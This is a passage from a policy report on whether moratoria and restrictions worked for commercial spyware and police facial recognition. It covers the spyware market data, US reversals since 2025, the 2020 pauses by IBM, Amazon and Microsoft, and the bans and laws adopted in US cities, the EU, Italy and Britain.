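If the measures worked, the spyware market should look different after 2021. The best public attempt to describe it is the Atlantic Council's dataset, built from company registries, news reports, court records and leaks. The first edition, published in September 2024, listed 435 entities in 42 countries that had been active at some point between 1992 and 2023. These included 49 vendors, 95 investors, 179 individuals, and various suppliers, subsidiaries, partners and holding companies. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) extended the data through 2024, bringing the total to 561 entities in 46 countries.

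The list grew by more than a quarter in a year, mostly because of better searching. Of the 130 added entries, only 43 dated from 2024, and the other 87 were older ones that the first edition had missed. Four of the 130 were vendors and 89 were investors or individuals, so the longer list is weak evidence of how much spyware the industry sells.

The dataset is also poorly suited to detecting a decline. Graham and colleagues counted a company as active if they found no record that it had closed, even when they found no sign that it was active in 2024. A vendor ruined by the blacklist could therefore remain in the data until it was formally closed. No public figures for the industry's revenue make up for this weakness. The Atlantic Council study traced the popular estimate of $12 billion a year to a 2019 newspaper article that gave no source for it.

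Estimates of the number of buyers are some evidence that the trade grew. British intelligence estimated in April 2023 that more than 80 countries had bought commercial spyware, and three years later its estimate was about 100. The two figures may not be directly comparable, since the later one covers spyware and other intrusion tools that governments could use against British targets. Still, the number would be unlikely to rise by a quarter if the market were collapsing.

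Whether vendors moved to escape the new rules is also unclear. Moving between jurisdictions was one of six patterns in the first edition, and Graham and colleagues found that all six held fairly steady through 2024. Spyware firms were already moving between countries before the United States began blacklisting them, so the practice can't be attributed to the blacklist, though it probably makes the blacklist less effective.

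Much of the trade also runs through middlemen, who are poorly covered in the data. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026) draws on interviews with people in the business, including some middlemen, and distinguishes brokers from resellers. Brokers typically buy a single component, such as a way of exploiting a software flaw, and sell it to a government or another broker. Resellers repackage a whole product, often with training and technical support, and tend to work from countries with few rules. In Mexico, Graham and colleagues identified ten resellers that had sold Pegasus to government buyers, apparently under misleading contracts that hid both the product and NSO's name. Some had been doing this since at least 2011, and they came to light only through leaks, research and documents that later Mexican governments released.

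*Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that middlemen have made possible sales that regional export controls would otherwise have blocked. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection* describes another little-known link in the supply chain, a company called Discover-Tech that helped spyware vendors infect phones through targeted advertisements. Someone used this method to put Candiru's spyware on devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera. An export blacklist that names only the vendor does not restrict helpers like these.

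The data also doesn't cover who uses spyware or against whom. Company registries in Israel, India, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates and the British Virgin Islands disclose little or nothing, so firms that want to avoid attention have good reason to register there. Because the researchers began with vendors that investigators had already exposed, a careful vendor with no known victims might be missing.

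The number of American investors in the dataset rose from 11 to 31 in a single year, making the United States the largest source of investors. Some of them backed companies that the US government was trying to isolate. In early 2025 an American firm, Integrity Partners, invested in Candiru, which had been on the Entity List for more than three years. Graham and colleagues called this an enforcement gap and proposed that the government require more disclosure of spyware investment.

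*Good News: U.S. Investment in Spyware Skyrockets!*, an article in the legal and security publication Lawfare, took the opposite view. It argued that American investment gives the US government a chance to exert more control over the industry. That may be true in principle, but having an owner that US regulators can reach changes a vendor's behaviour only if the regulators act.

The 2024 study also argued against a complete ban, predicting that it would strengthen governments' demands for special access to encrypted messages and so weaken everyone's security. The same objection would apply to a moratorium while it lasted. The study argued instead for making the market more transparent and steering it towards responsible buyers. Much of the American policy of those years was consistent with that approach, which depends on a government willing to keep distinguishing good vendors from bad ones.

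### The reversals since 2025

In August 2025 the Trump administration lifted the stop-work order on ICE's contract with Paragon. By then the American private equity firm AE Industrial Partners had bought Paragon and merged it with REDLattice. American ownership may have made it easier for Paragon to pass the executive order's counterintelligence test, but the test of improper use by foreign governments should have become harder to pass. Earlier that year WhatsApp had found that more than 90 of its users had been targeted with Paragon's spyware, and researchers confirmed that journalists and activists in Italy were among the victims.

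What ICE did with the contract is still unclear. Its acting director, Todd Lyons, confirmed in a letter to lawmakers on 1 April 2026 that he had approved the use of spyware by the agency's investigators, but he didn't name the product. He said its use would comply with the Constitution and Order 14093, and that it was meant for use against foreign terrorist organisations and the fentanyl trade (ICE, 2026). A procurement notice showed that the Paragon contract had closed on 20 January. In May the Department of Homeland Security said ICE no longer had any relationship with Paragon or the company that had acquired it, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE to gain access to sophisticated foreign-made spyware*. If both statements are accurate, ICE had either moved to another vendor's spyware or approved a tool it no longer had.

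Congress has not been able to find out which. Rep. Summer Lee and two colleagues asked in October 2025 for the agency's legal justification, its targets and its records of compliance with the order, according to *Rep. Summer Lee, Colleagues Slam DHS Response* (Office of Rep. Summer Lee, 2026). In July 2026 Senator Gary Peters was still asking ICE for much the same information, in a letter that the Senate's homeland security committee published (HSGAC, 2026). His staff had been requesting a briefing since December without a substantive reply.

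The Treasury has also retreated. In December 2025 it lifted sanctions it had imposed the year before on three senior figures linked to Intellexa. The Greek court convicted one of them two months later. The removals did not in themselves lift the sanctions that the Treasury had imposed on companies in March 2024.

NSO has been trying to win over the Trump administration. In autumn 2025 it announced that American investors had acquired it, a deal that the Biden White House had warned American companies against. Late that year David Friedman, once Trump's bankruptcy lawyer and later his ambassador to Israel, became its chairman. As of May 2026 the status of the purchase was unclear, and NSO was still on the Commerce Department's blacklist, four and a half years after it was added.

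Michigan Public quoted Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who saw "erosion" in a policy that had peaked under Biden. The word fits, because the administration has so far weakened the measures without openly repealing them. Order 14093 still seems to be in force, since ICE claimed in April 2026 to be following it and Peters asked for proof in July. But the executive branch decides for itself whether a product is too risky to use, and outsiders have not seen its reasoning in the Paragon case.

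How easily each restriction can disappear depends largely on who can undo it. A president can revoke an executive order, and departments under his control can drop a sanction or a blacklisting without a vote in Congress. NSO needs a court to lift the WhatsApp injunction, which a friendly administration cannot cancel on its own. Access Now has sought similar protection for the limits on government purchases. Responding to the Paragon contract, it urged Congress to write Order 14093 into law and called on the Department of Homeland Security to suspend all its spyware contracts until an independent check confirmed that they complied.

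## Why did IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stop selling facial recognition to police, and did they keep to it?

When critics asked spyware vendors to stop selling, the vendors defended their procedures and carried on. But between 8 and 11 June 2020, about two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced limits on selling facial recognition. No law required the limits, and each company set its own terms, which differed a good deal.

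### What each company promised

IBM was the first to stop. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress on 8 June that the company "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software", and he opposed using such technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling, according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). Digital Trends' *IBM will no longer develop or research facial recognition tech* reported that IBM was also ending development and research, neither of which Heyns had included in his proposed weapons moratorium. Krishna called for a "national dialogue" on whether and how police should use the technology, as CRN's *Arvind Krishna* reported, but he set no date or condition for IBM's return, so its exit was closer to a ban than a moratorium.

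Amazon followed on 10 June with a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its image and video analysis service, which can compare faces across pictures. Amazon hoped the year would give Congress time to pass rules, and it let groups that search for missing children and trafficking victims keep using the service, according to DW's *Amazon bans police use of facial recognition tech* (2020). The moratorium would have expired after a year whether or not Congress acted. On 18 May 2021 Amazon extended it indefinitely, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2021).

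Only Microsoft set a real condition for ending its ban on sales. Its president, Brad Smith, said on 11 June that it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments "until we have a national law in place grounded in human rights" (Los Angeles Times, *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police*, 2020).

| Company | What it withheld in June 2020 | What would end the halt | Was the condition met? |
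|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | General-purpose facial recognition, from all customers | Nothing stated | There was none to meet |
| Amazon | Rekognition, from police | One year passing; since May 2021, nothing stated | The year passed without a federal law, and Amazon kept the pause |
| Microsoft | Facial recognition, from US police departments | A national law grounded in human rights | No |

Congress has still not passed the kind of law Microsoft asked for. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, September 2026) reported that members were trying again with a bill that would require explicit authorisation from Congress for federal biometric systems.

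### The evidence of bias

Researchers had already shown that these companies' products worked much better on some faces than on others. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft, tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face is male or female. The test used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled by sex and skin tone. IBM's program misclassified almost 35% of darker-skinned women, about 12% of darker-skinned men, 7% of lighter-skinned women and less than 1% of lighter-skinned men, so sex and skin tone both mattered. Consumer Reports mentioned the gap between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men when IBM quit the business. Microsoft's program misclassified about 21% of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men.

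Amazon was not in that study, but Buolamwini and Deborah Raji later found the same pattern in an August 2018 version of Rekognition. In 2019, researchers cited their result in a letter urging Amazon to stop selling the service to law enforcement, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*. Amazon disputed the findings.

Both audits measured how well software guesses a person's sex, but a detective with a suspect's photograph usually wants to know whether two pictures show the same person. The ACLU tested this kind of matching in 2018 by using Rekognition to compare photographs of members of Congress with police mugshots. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members, who the ACLU said were disproportionately people of colour.

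Amazon objected to the threshold the ACLU had used. Rekognition gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and the user decides how high a score counts as a match. The ACLU had used the default setting of 80%, and Amazon argued that the false matches showed the need for a threshold suited to the task, not a flaw in the technology. A higher threshold does reduce false matches, but it also misses some real ones, and the safeguard depends on each police force choosing the right setting. Outsiders also had little to check Amazon's accuracy against, because it had not submitted its algorithms to the US standards agency, NIST, which tests many vendors' products.

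### Why they acted in June 2020

Amazon had been under pressure for two years. The ACLU disclosed in 2018 that the company was selling Rekognition to police, then led a coalition demanding that it stop (ACLU, 2020). Employees also raised the issue. Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, told staff in 2018 that he felt positive about the service's value to customers, including police (Khalili, *Amazon forbids police from using its facial recognition tech*). Shareholders voted on proposals about Rekognition at the annual meeting on 27 May 2020, two days after Floyd's death (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*).

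None of this had been enough. CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year* notes that Jassy had defended police use as recently as that February, and links the reversal to the protests. *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* (Pisani, 2020) reports that Amazon gave no reason for acting when it did. Still, three competitors changed their public position within four days, and the protests are the only event that explains the timing for all of them.

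The campaign probably explains why the companies acted on facial recognition. In June 2020 they could instead have offered donations or reviewed another product they sold to police. But there were already published error rates for facial recognition, a list of politicians it had wrongly matched, and an organised coalition with a specific demand. Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* credits the audits and years of outside pressure for a decision that seemed sudden. Access Now took part in such campaigns, so it had an interest in that explanation, but the sequence of events supports it.

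Microsoft had a further reason to speak up. Bekker (2020) reported that critics targeted the company that week because IBM and Amazon had already acted.

The calls that plausibly mattered were those the ACLU's coalition and the researchers addressed to Amazon by name. The UN calls are a poor explanation. Kaye's 2019 call for a moratorium covered facial recognition, but he formally addressed it to states. OHCHR's call for a moratorium at peaceful assemblies came later in June, after all three companies had acted. In announcing their decisions, the companies appealed to Congress and referred to the American debate on policing.

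Clearview AI, an American company that lets police search a vast collection of photographs copied from websites and social media, faced the same pressure but never paused sales. Police were its main market, whereas IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had large businesses elsewhere and reputations to protect with customers and staff who had nothing to do with policing.

### How much business they gave up

Microsoft's pledge ruled out future sales but ended no existing ones. Smith said that the company did not supply facial recognition to any US police department at the time, and he attributed this to principles it had already adopted. His account fits an April 2019 Reuters report that Microsoft had turned down a California police force that wanted facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. Microsoft also promised stricter reviews of any customer wanting to use the technology at scale, according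 to CRN's *Microsoft Won't Sell Facial Recognition Tech To Police*.

Amazon had police customers but never published how many or what they paid, and IBM did not put a figure on its losses. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the pauses were a financial sacrifice or cost the companies little. By the day after Amazon announced its pause, some campaigners had dismissed it as a "public relations stunt" (Thorbecke, 2020, *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*).

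### Amazon's pause became narrower

Amazon announced a moratorium on "police use" of its facial recognition, but the rule in its service terms is narrower. The AWS terms, in a version updated since December 2025, apply the moratorium to use of Rekognition's "face comparison feature by police departments in connection with criminal investigations" and exempt searches for missing persons. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* checked archived copies of the terms. They had no mention of a moratorium on 24 June 2020, but by 26 June, about two weeks after the announcement, they had one limited to criminal investigations. Amazon may have intended this limit all along and left it out of its two-paragraph blog post, but its public promise was broader.

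Amazon's moratorium covers only face comparison in criminal investigations. Police may still use Rekognition to analyse a face, for instance to guess a person's sex. Buolamwini and Raji found the bias in that function. Police may also compare faces for other purposes.

A larger doubt is whether "police departments" includes federal agencies. The same terms set rules for any "law enforcement agency" that uses face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person must make decisions that affect someone's civil liberties, sustained surveillance of an individual needs independent review except in emergencies, and the agency must publicly disclose its use. Amazon offers an FBI statement as a model for the disclosure. These rules would have little use if the moratorium covered every such agency. They may be meant for foreign agencies or for after the moratorium ends, but on a plain reading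 they also leave room for use by an agency like the FBI, which investigates crimes and is not usually called a police department.

In January 2024 FedScoop reported that the US Justice Department's inventory of AI systems listed an early-stage FBI project using Amazon's Rekognition, called Project Tyr. According to the inventory, the FBI meant to customise the tool to find images containing nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information". The inventory did not mention facial recognition, and the FBI may not have been using face comparison, because Rekognition can recognise objects without comparing faces and customers need separate permission for each function. But the FBI had tested Rekognition's face matching on surveillance footage from 2018, according to a 2019 press report that FedScoop cites.

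Amazon called any suggestion that it had relaxed the moratorium "false" and said that nothing in the disclosure showed a violation. When Computer Weekly asked whether the moratorium applied to federal agencies, Amazon restated its position on police departments. The FBI declined to comment to either publication. A Justice Department spokesman described a new board that would oversee the department's use of AI, but did not say whether the project involved face matching. Caitlin Seeley George of the campaign group Fight for the Future told FedScoop that a company can "decide the barriers of what their word means". Amazon's replies support her point, because they left unclear whom the moratorium covers.

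Amazon's compliance is also disputed in the UK. Its executives describe the moratorium as worldwide, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*. A former employee, Charles Forrest, has alleged in a British legal case that Amazon sold Rekognition to UK police. Amazon replied that it does not let police use the face comparison feature. Both statements could be true if the police bought Rekognition for its other features.

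In November 2026 the Guardian reported, citing leaked documents and military sources, that Israel's military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's servers for a facial recognition project. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* relays the allegation that the military used Rekognition early in the Gaza war to look for hostages and people it suspected of terrorism. This would not breach Amazon's moratorium, which applies to police. The Israeli military would not discuss its contracts. AWS said it had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud.

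That answer matters for the police moratorium too, because if Amazon can't see what a customer is doing with Rekognition, it has to rely on police departments to obey the contract or on someone else to report them. It can refuse accounts to customers it knows are police departments, but a breach by a contractor or a mislabelled account would be hard to detect. Staff have continued to press the company. Saunders (2026), in *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition*, reports that the employee group launched petitions after the Guardian's story, demanding among other things an end to such sales.

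### Microsoft and IBM since 2020

Microsoft has kept its ban in writing and added further restrictions. It tells customers that use of its Azure face recognition services "by or for" US police departments has been "strictly prohibited" since 11 June 2020. The ban therefore also covers contractors who would run searches on a department's behalf. Since 2022 Microsoft has required customers to apply for access to facial recognition and explain what they want it for. In the same announcement it said that it would retire features that guess a person's sex or age, the kind of tool that Buolamwini and Gebru had tested.

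In 2024 Microsoft added a similar rule to the terms of its Azure OpenAI service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. Biometric Update reported that the terms also bar law enforcement worldwide from using the service for real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras, in uncontrolled settings.

Microsoft's ban also has a gap at the federal level. Its code of conduct for AI services bars facial recognition by or for "a state or local police department in the United States", but that clause does not name federal agencies. Police in other countries face looser limits than American police.

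Whether IBM kept its commitment depends on what "general purpose" means. In August 2023 The Verge and the British newsroom Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had signed a contract worth about $70 million for a UK government biometrics platform, which was to include face matching for police and immigration officials. IBM replied that its 2020 commitment stood and that the platform did not support mass surveillance. The contract may fit the wording of Krishna's letter, since a system built for one government is arguably not general-purpose software, but the letter gave the impression that IBM was getting out of facial recognition.

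### Who supplied the police instead

Smith warned in 2020 that company pauses could backfire. In remarks carried by Prothom Alo's *Microsoft won’t sell facial recognition tech to police*, he said the public would be no safer if the responsible companies left the market to firms "not prepared to take a stand", and that only Congress could guarantee protection. The argument suited Microsoft, which wanted federal rules to bind its competitors too, but it was also a fair description of the market, since police could still buy from other vendors.

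Clearview is still selling to the US government. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, found that the Bureau of Indian Affairs, a federal agency with its own police, was using Clearview's software months before it published a notice seeking six accounts without competitive bidding. This is weak evidence that Clearview took business the others had refused, because the bureau wanted the accounts for missing-person cases, which Amazon's moratorium allows. Showing that it did would require before-and-after records from police departments that had used Amazon's Rekognition, and those departments are hard to identify without a customer list.

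The federal government has meanwhile started supplying facial recognition itself. Immigration agents carry a smartphone app called Mobile Fortify, which scans the face of someone they meet and searches for it in several government databases. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes its use during a large enforcement campaign in Minnesota earlier in 2026, including in Minneapolis, where Floyd was killed. In June, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reported that a Department of Homeland Security document included plans to issue the technology to local police, some of whom already had access. A police department that Microsoft would turn away as a customer could then search faces through the federal app instead.

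## Did calls to halt facial recognition change law and police practice?

Police who can't buy facial recognition from one company can buy it from another or use a tool their government supplies, so only public authorities could stop them altogether. In 2020 and 2021 the UN human rights office, OHCHR, asked states to suspend some uses of the technology, and the European Union's data protection bodies asked for a ban. Several cities and one national regulator had already acted.

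### What the UN and EU bodies asked for

OHCHR's concerns about facial recognition began with its use at protests. Its *Impact of new technologies on the promotion and protection of human rights* (2020) explains that police looking for one person in a crowd have to process the face of everyone who passes the camera. OHCHR feared that people would stay away from demonstrations if they expected police to identify them, and warned that even a low error rate could wrongly flag hundreds of people in a large crowd.

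The five measures that authorities had to take before its moratorium on use at peaceful assemblies could end were to:

- check for human rights risks before and throughout use
- set up independent oversight
- pass strict data protection laws
- consult the public and disclose suppliers and accuracy
- ask private suppliers to make human rights checks of their own

OHCHR evidently expected some governments to keep using facial recognition despite calls for a moratorium, because it also advised those that did to have a clear legal basis and to consider requiring police to get permission from an independent body, preferably a court.

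In September 2021 the High Commissioner, Michelle Bachelet, widened the request to all public spaces, on the same conditions. Her report, OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), also called for a moratorium on high-risk AI, but only until "adequate safeguards" existed. That condition was much vaguer, and a government could easily declare it met.

At the same session, the UN Human Rights Council passed a resolution recognising that AI used for facial recognition could pose serious risks to privacy. OHCHR's follow-up, *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2022), covered the monitoring of public spaces, hacking tools and encryption. The Council's response counts as discussion on the outcome scale.

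The EU's EDPB and EDPS went further than OHCHR. They wanted to ban all automated recognition of people in publicly accessible places, whether by face, voice or gait, and whether by police or private security. The European Commission's draft AI Act would have banned only live identification by police, with exceptions. The two bodies argued that identifying protesters from recordings would deter people as much as identifying them live. They also predicted that there would almost always be enough suspects at large to justify continuous scanning.

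### Cities and states that stopped

San Francisco acted before any of these calls. On 14 May 2019 its Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 to bar city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. Somerville, Massachusetts, and the Californian cities of Oakland and Berkeley followed that year. Boston's council voted for a ban on 24 June 2020, the same date as OHCHR's report. In September 2020 Portland, Oregon, extended its ban to private businesses in places open to the public.

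OHCHR's first call therefore can't have caused the early American bans. If anything, the bans influenced OHCHR, since it described the cities' existing bans and moratoria as "a welcome approach". Local campaigns and the published error rates are better explanations.

| Place and date | Who decided | What had to stop | Planned end | Link to the calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, May 2019 | Board of Supervisors | Use by city departments | None | None, since it came first |
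| Morocco, August 2019 | Data protection regulator | Public and private use | End of 2019, later end of 2020 | Three months after Kaye's report; before OHCHR's calls |
| New Orleans, December 2020 | City Council | Use by the city, including police | None | None known |
| Virginia, 2021 | State legislature | Use by local and campus police | A state law authorising use | None known |
| Italy, December 2021 | Parliament | Facial recognition cameras in public places, with an exemption for police | A new law or end of 2023, later end of 2025 | The law cites EU data protection rules and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights |

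Local bans on facial recognition are harder to enforce than to pass. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had several times asked other agencies to run facial recognition searches for them, despite the city's ban.

In July 2022, the New Orleans city council reversed a ban it had passed about nineteen months earlier and let police use facial recognition to investigate violent crimes. Homicides had risen, the police were short of officers, and the mayor, LaToya Cantrell, wanted the tool back. The new rule did not allow general surveillance, but in May 2025 the Washington Post reported that officers had received automatic alerts for about two years from a private camera network that scanned faces in the street. The police chief had paused the alerts in April.

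Virginia's reversal differed in that the original law had provided for it. The 2021 law barred local police from using facial recognition unless a state statute expressly authorised it, which in effect made it a moratorium. The legislature passed such a statute the next year. Supporters argued that the software helped to solve serious crimes and had become more accurate. The new law required the software to score at least 98% in federal accuracy tests, banned tracking people live in public, and barred police from using a match as grounds for a warrant. The halt lasted only a year, but the law that ended it placed limits on police that they had not had before.

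California's moratorium shows the weakness of a fixed end date. The state suspended facial recognition in police body cameras for three years from January 2020. A bill to extend the suspension failed, and the suspension expired in January 2023 regardless of whether the original concerns had been addressed.

### Morocco and Italy

Morocco's data protection regulator, the CNDP, announced a moratorium on facial recognition in August 2019 and extended it to the end of 2020 while it held hearings. Kaye's report, published in May 2019, had covered the technology and may have had some influence, but a privacy regulator had its own reasons to look at facial recognition. The CNDP's powers were also limited, because the country's data protection law does not cover data collected for national defence or state security.

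Italy's moratorium came closest to the national halt that Bachelet had requested three months earlier. Parliament suspended the installation and use of facial recognition cameras in public places, by public authorities and private companies, until a law regulated them or until the end of 2023. In 2023 it extended the deadline by two years, so the halt formally lasted at least four years.

Italy's moratorium law exempted crime-fighting authorities. Police could still use the technology if the data protection authority, the Garante, gave a favourable opinion, and courts and prosecutors did not need one. The moratorium therefore applied mostly to town councils and businesses. The Garante was still an obstacle for the police. In April 2021 it had refused to approve a live facial recognition system that the interior ministry wanted, because no law provided a basis for it.

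The Garante also sits on the EDPB, so the EU bodies' call could plausibly have influenced the Italian debate. But it can't have been the origin of the moratorium, because Filippo Sensi, a member of parliament, had proposed a suspension in April 2021, two months before the EU bodies published their opinion.

### The European Union's partial ban

Calls for a full ban came closest to success in the European Union. In October 2021 the European Parliament voted 377 to 248 for a resolution calling for a permanent ban on automated recognition of people in public spaces and a moratorium on police facial recognition until it complied with fundamental rights. The resolution was not binding, but the Parliament also had a vote on the AI Act, which would be binding. In June 2023 the Parliament adopted a negotiating position that would ban all live biometric identification in public. The member states'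 governments wanted to keep exceptions for the police, and the two sides compromised that December.

The result, which has applied since February 2025, forbids police to use live biometric identification in publicly accessible places except for three purposes:

- searching for particular missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
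- finding a suspect in one of sixteen kinds of serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

Each use needs prior approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, police can start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours, and if it is refused, they must stop and delete the data. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. The ban applies without exceptions in any member state that has not passed a national law allowing its police to use them.

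The campaign for a full ban probably tightened the text of the EU's AI Act. The Commission's draft would have let police use facial recognition to look for suspects in 32 categories of offence with a maximum sentence of three years or more. But the draft was already structured as a ban with three exceptions, and the final text kept that structure. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor had objected to the structure, so they lost on their main point.

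They also failed to win a ban on identifying people from recorded footage. The Act treats this as high-risk, with duties that take effect later than the ban on live use. In October 2026 Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), a digest of surveillance news, linked to a report that French police were using footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters. The ban does not cover searches of this kind, made after the event.

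In March 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, which the government intended to include Budapest's Pride march. Attending a banned march is not on the Act's list of serious crimes, so whether the Hungarian law conflicts with the Act depends largely on whether police identify people live or afterwards. The EU bodies had said this distinction made little difference to the people being identified.

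British campaigners disagree about whether the Act is worth copying. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, the civil liberties group's advice to the British government, supports a similar model, which bans live recognition by default and requires police to have a serious reason and independent authorisation to use it. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* warns against this model, calling the Act's safeguards "at best vague and at worst circumventable".

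### Britain carried on

In July 2019 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee asked the government for a moratorium on police facial recognition, with no further trials until there was legislation, guidance on how to run trials, and a system of oversight. The committee had more standing in Britain than any UN expert, but it couldn't bind the government either. Six months later London's Metropolitan Police announced that it was moving from trials to regular use.

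The courts had more effect, though they didn't stop the technology. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, because its rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force could comply by rewriting its rules, and it later resumed using the technology. In 2026 the Metropolitan Police won a case about its own policy. According to the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the court found that the policy complied with human rights law.

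The Met's cameras compare passing faces with a watchlist, mostly of people wanted by the police or the courts. The force says more than three million faces passed the cameras in 2025, and that it has made over 2,100 arrests with the technology since the start of 2024. It first used vans, then fixed cameras on lampposts and other street furniture in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported plans to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. Crow's Nest relayed reports of permanent ones on Oxford Street in December.

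Other uses are also spreading. On 20 November Big Brother Watch (2026), a British privacy group, criticised a Met trial in which 100 officers carry handheld devices that can scan people's faces on the street. The Home Office, the interior ministry, has spent £11 million on tripling the number of facial recognition vans in England and Wales. It is also considering live recognition at transport hubs and public events to enforce immigration law, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026).

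The Met has deployed facial recognition without a law written for the purpose. This is the central complaint in Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), and the group wants the Met to halt deployment until Parliament legislates. The committee made nearly the same request in 2019. The government agrees that existing legal requirements are a "vast patchwork" but not that police should wait for better ones.

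The Home Office consulted the public from December 2025 to February 2026, and on 4 November announced that it would legislate. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), it promises specific powers and duties for police and other public bodies, and a single independent body to oversee them. Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that the oversight body could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. One statutory code of practice would set standards for police, and another would set them for shops and other businesses.

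None of this was law by late November. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), dated 17 November, William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but was still waiting for the government to lay its Police Reform Bill before Parliament. He wanted to know how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, which safeguards would be in the act and which only in the code, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. He had also watched recent deployments and found that practice differed between forces.

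Britain may thus end up with much of what the committee wanted in place before police continued using facial recognition, but at least seven years late and without the halt. The Home Office attributes its plans to the consultation. The 2019 call may have helped keep the idea of legislation alive, but there is no record that it delayed the use of any cameras.

### What the police count and what critics answer

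Arrests are the main evidence for the technology. The Croydon pilot led to 173 arrests, including those of people wanted for rape and kidnap. Over 470,000 people passed the cameras, which is about 2,700 for each arrest. Across London, the Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests using the technology in the year to September 2025. More than a quarter concerned violence against women and girls, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025).

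Arrests are a benefit, but the count doesn't show how many of these people the police would have found anyway. The Metropolitan Police's log for the year, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), gives some idea of what a typical day produces. On 6 and 8 January, officers ran four deployments, in Ilford, Harrow, Harlesden and Hammersmith. In about 22 hours the cameras scanned some 61,000 faces and raised 33 alerts. Fifteen alerts led to arrest, four to another outcome and fourteen to no action. None was recorded as false, though one was unconfirmed. A correct alert may lead to no action because the watchlist also includes people whom police only want to check on. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, for example, police stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7.

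The Met's four watchlists in January each held between 16,834 and 16,846 people, which suggests that it took essentially the same list to four different parts of London. The government's proposed law would allow facial recognition only where officers believe that wanted people could be present. If a list of nearly 17,000 names can satisfy that test on any high street, the test will rule out very little, as the EU data protection bodies warned in 2021.

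The police also have a good answer to concerns about accuracy. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported ten false alerts in the year to September 2025, none of which led to an arrest. That is about 1% of the number of arrests made using the technology, and a far smaller share of the millions of faces scanned. The Met says that tests by the National Physical Laboratory found its system balanced across ethnic groups and sexes at the settings it uses.

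But eight of those ten people were black. Ten cases are too few to measure bias, and the figure depends partly on who walks past the cameras and who is on the watchlist, but the proportion is high enough to need an explanation. Big Brother Watch also cites a man whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. His case does not necessarily contradict the Met's claim, which covers only its own live cameras over particular periods, since searches of recorded images can also go wrong.

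The government's strongest claim is that crime fell in the Croydon pilot area, where the Met reported 10.5% less crime than a year earlier and 21% fewer offences linked to violence against women and girls. But a comparison with the previous year can't isolate the effect of the cameras from that of other changes, including the extra officers who have to stand nearby to act on alerts. A comparison with similar areas without cameras would be needed to show whether crime fell there too, or moved there from Croydon.

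A trial on London's railways went much worse than the use of facial recognition in Croydon. Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that rail police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, which led to one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. Police in Croydon scanned fewer faces and made 173 arrests, so the results probably depend heavily on where police put the cameras and whom they are looking for.

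On 25 November the Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into whether policing technologies are "delivering the intended benefits" (*New inquiry*, 2026). The 2019 committee had wanted a system of evaluation in place before any more trials, but the new inquiry will evaluate facial recognition when London's police already use it every week.

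## What did diplomacy make of the 2013 call for moratoria on autonomous weapons?

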